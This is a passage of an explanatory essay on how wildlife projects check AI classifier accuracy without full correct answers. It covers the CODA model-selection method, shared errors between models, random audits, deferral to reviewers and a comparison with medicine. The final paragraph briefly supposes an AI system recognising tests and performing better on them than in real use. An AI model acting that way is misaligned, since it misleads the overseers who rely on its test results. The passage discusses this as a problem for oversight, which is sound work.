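The weighted total is 13,800 errors, or 1.4%. Dividing the 105 errors found by the 1,000 checks would wrongly give 10.5%. Most of the estimated errors, about 9,800, are in the high-scoring group, which a project that reviews only doubtful images would never check. That estimate is rough because it rests on just five errors.

Choosing between several models takes fewer labels than measuring how good any of them is. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called CODA, which runs all the candidate models on the project's own images and adds up their scores to give each image a provisional label. From these labels it estimates which categories each model confuses and how likely each model is to be the best. It then selects the image whose correct label should most reduce the uncertainty about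 which model is best. An expert labels that image, CODA updates its estimates, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested CODA on 26 tasks, from wildlife pictures to online comments. In more than half of them, it found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels. On iWildCam, a set of camera-trap images, the model it selected was 2.0 points less accurate than the best one, averaged over the first 100 labels. The gap was 2.9 points when the expert labelled random images.

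CODA did worse than random checking on several tasks. In one, it chose a model that gave the same answer every time, because it had underestimated how uneven the categories were. Wildlife collections are uneven too, but Kay and colleagues call these failures exceptional and point out that CODA coped with the uneven categories in iWildCam. Still, CODA selects for the highest overall accuracy, and the model that has it may not be the best one for a rare species.

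The labels CODA collects are not a random sample, so a project cannot estimate the chosen model's error rate simply by counting the errors among them. Even if the sample were random, 25 checks without an error would still allow an error rate of 11%. A project can use CODA to choose a model and then draw a fresh random sample to measure its error rate.

Between checks, a change in scores can show that a new one is needed. If the share of animal images scoring above 0.9 drops from 80% to 60% after a change of cameras, someone should check a new sample. Steady scores are much weaker evidence that accuracy has held, since the Amazonian fish application assigned about the same probabilities to wrong names as to right ones. Kay and colleagues note that methods for judging models from their predictions alone have often tracked accuracy poorly, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

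### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A second model seems to offer a free check. How much its agreement is worth depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 90% of the time and there are only two possible names:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81% | 88% |
| Models disagree | 18% | 4% |
| Both models wrong | 1% | 8% |
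| Share of agreed names that are right | 99% | 92% |

With shared errors, the models agree more often, but their agreement adds little to the 90% that either offers alone.

Models trained on the same pictures are likely to make the same mistakes. If iNaturalist users have mislabelled a snail, every model that learns from those labels can repeat the error. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) lists the wrong names that people most often failed to reject from three bird classifiers. Two of the three classifiers confused California gulls with western gulls, and all three mistook Acadian flycatchers for close relatives.

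Classifiers trained on different data can still make the same errors. In Spain, the two classifiers that Santoro and colleagues tested had different designs and largely separate training sets, yet both made rabbits and hares seem far too widespread. People also find some of the same pictures difficult as models do. In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the pictures it got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong.

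CODA can have the same problem because it starts from the models' consensus. If every candidate model calls a wildcat a domestic cat, the provisional name is wrong and no disagreement prompts the expert to check it. Files on which the models disagree are worth checking, but an expert who checks only those will miss the errors that all the models share.

### Lessons for overseeing other AI systems

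Wildlife researchers have judged AI output without a full set of correct answers for about a decade, and several of their habits would suit other fields. The most firmly supported habit is testing a system where people will use it, because accuracy has fallen far at some new sites. O'Shea-Wheller, quoted by the University of Exeter, calls this the only reliable way to find out how well a model will work. Ammar and colleagues warn that when a large model's training data is undisclosed, a high score may reflect memorised test material. They recommend testing on data newer than the training set, which a camera project collects every month.

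A single test soon goes out of date, so some random, blind checking has to continue for as long as the system runs. For example, a project that checks 300 files a month and has a usual error rate of 2% will find about six errors a month. If it investigates any month with 12 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate rises to 5%, it has roughly an 80% chance of noticing in the first month.

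A system makes better use of human reviewers if it can defer to them on hard images. The model that Bondi and colleagues used deferred about 1% of the Serengeti images. It was right on 97.8% of the rest but would have been right on only 57.7% of the deferred images. The benefit depends on whether the confidence scores identify the hard images, and testing this requires including confident answers in the random checks.

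Later reviewers also need the original images or recordings. Gooliaff and Hodges ask researchers to share raw images along with each person's label, so that others can reclassify the influential images. This is harder when a device in the field analyses its recordings and keeps only the results. Ammar and colleagues recommend keeping minimum logs and a record of what such devices discard.

More opinions about a photograph cannot add information that the photograph lacks. Gooliaff and Hodges therefore want physical or genetic evidence when the presence of a look-alike species has to be certain. In other fields, the equivalent might be an inspection, a laboratory test or a measurement that does not rely on the same software.

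Checking identifications is expensive, so the amount of checking has to depend on the decision the results will inform. The British Bat Survey, for instance, concentrates its experts on species that are rare or difficult to identify. Ammar and colleagues advise setting the standard of evidence before anyone acts on the output, and keeping it separate from the threshold for a detection. For example, a score high enough to flag a possible bat for review may be far too weak to justify stopping a building project.

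### Whether there is time to check

Careful review can harm wildlife if it delays protection. Volunteers in the Spanish project took 443 days to label about 677,000 images, which one of the AI models could have processed in about 21 hours. Huebner, Palmer and Packer consider human supervision essential, but they warn in *Human Supervision is Key to Achieving Accurate AI-assisted Wildlife Identifications* that the growing demand for volunteers lengthens the wait before anyone can act on the data. The Applied Ecologist argues for using AI labels without full review when decisions are urgent.

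Experts can check a random sample even when checking everything would take too long. One expert can check 3,000 images in under three hours, whether the collection has one million or a hundred million. Under the deferral scheme that Bondi and colleagues describe, people would review images for about three hours a month instead of 302. Agencies can also sometimes act before the check is done, for example by asking ships to slow down at once and withdrawing the request if an analyst rejects the detection.

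The objection is harder to answer for very rare species. If an animal appears in ten of 100,000 images, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including any of them. The project can't measure recall for that animal with any random sample it can afford to label, so it should report that recall is unknown.

### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Medical imaging has many of the same problems, and O'Shea-Wheller and Murray's essay draws on both fields. Bondi and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which incorrect advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, much as wrong labels misled the people looking for animals.

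A method that works on wildlife images does not always work on medical ones. CODA did better than random checking on the camera-trap images but worse than random on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images. The difference may be due to the number of categories rather than the field, since the tumour task had only two and the wildlife task had many more. Even so, a hospital should test such a method on its own images before relying on it.

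Errors are also easier to discover in medicine than in ecology. A doctor can often confirm a suspicious scan with a biopsy, and a patient whose tumour the software missed may return with symptoms. When software misses a bat, there is no similar follow-up to reveal the error. However, ecologists often need only an average over thousands of pictures, so they can correct for errors without knowing which pictures are wrong, whereas a patient needs the right answer for one scan.

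Unlike wild animals, people may change their behaviour to defeat a classifier. Ammar and colleagues note that people who trade wildlife online alter their wording and pictures to avoid detection. Traders can adapt once they learn what the software catches, so last month's error rate is a poor guide to next month's. An AI system that could recognise a test would cause a similar problem, because it might perform better on the test than in ordinary use. Checking random samples of its real work would still be informative, as long as the system could not predict which answers someone would check.
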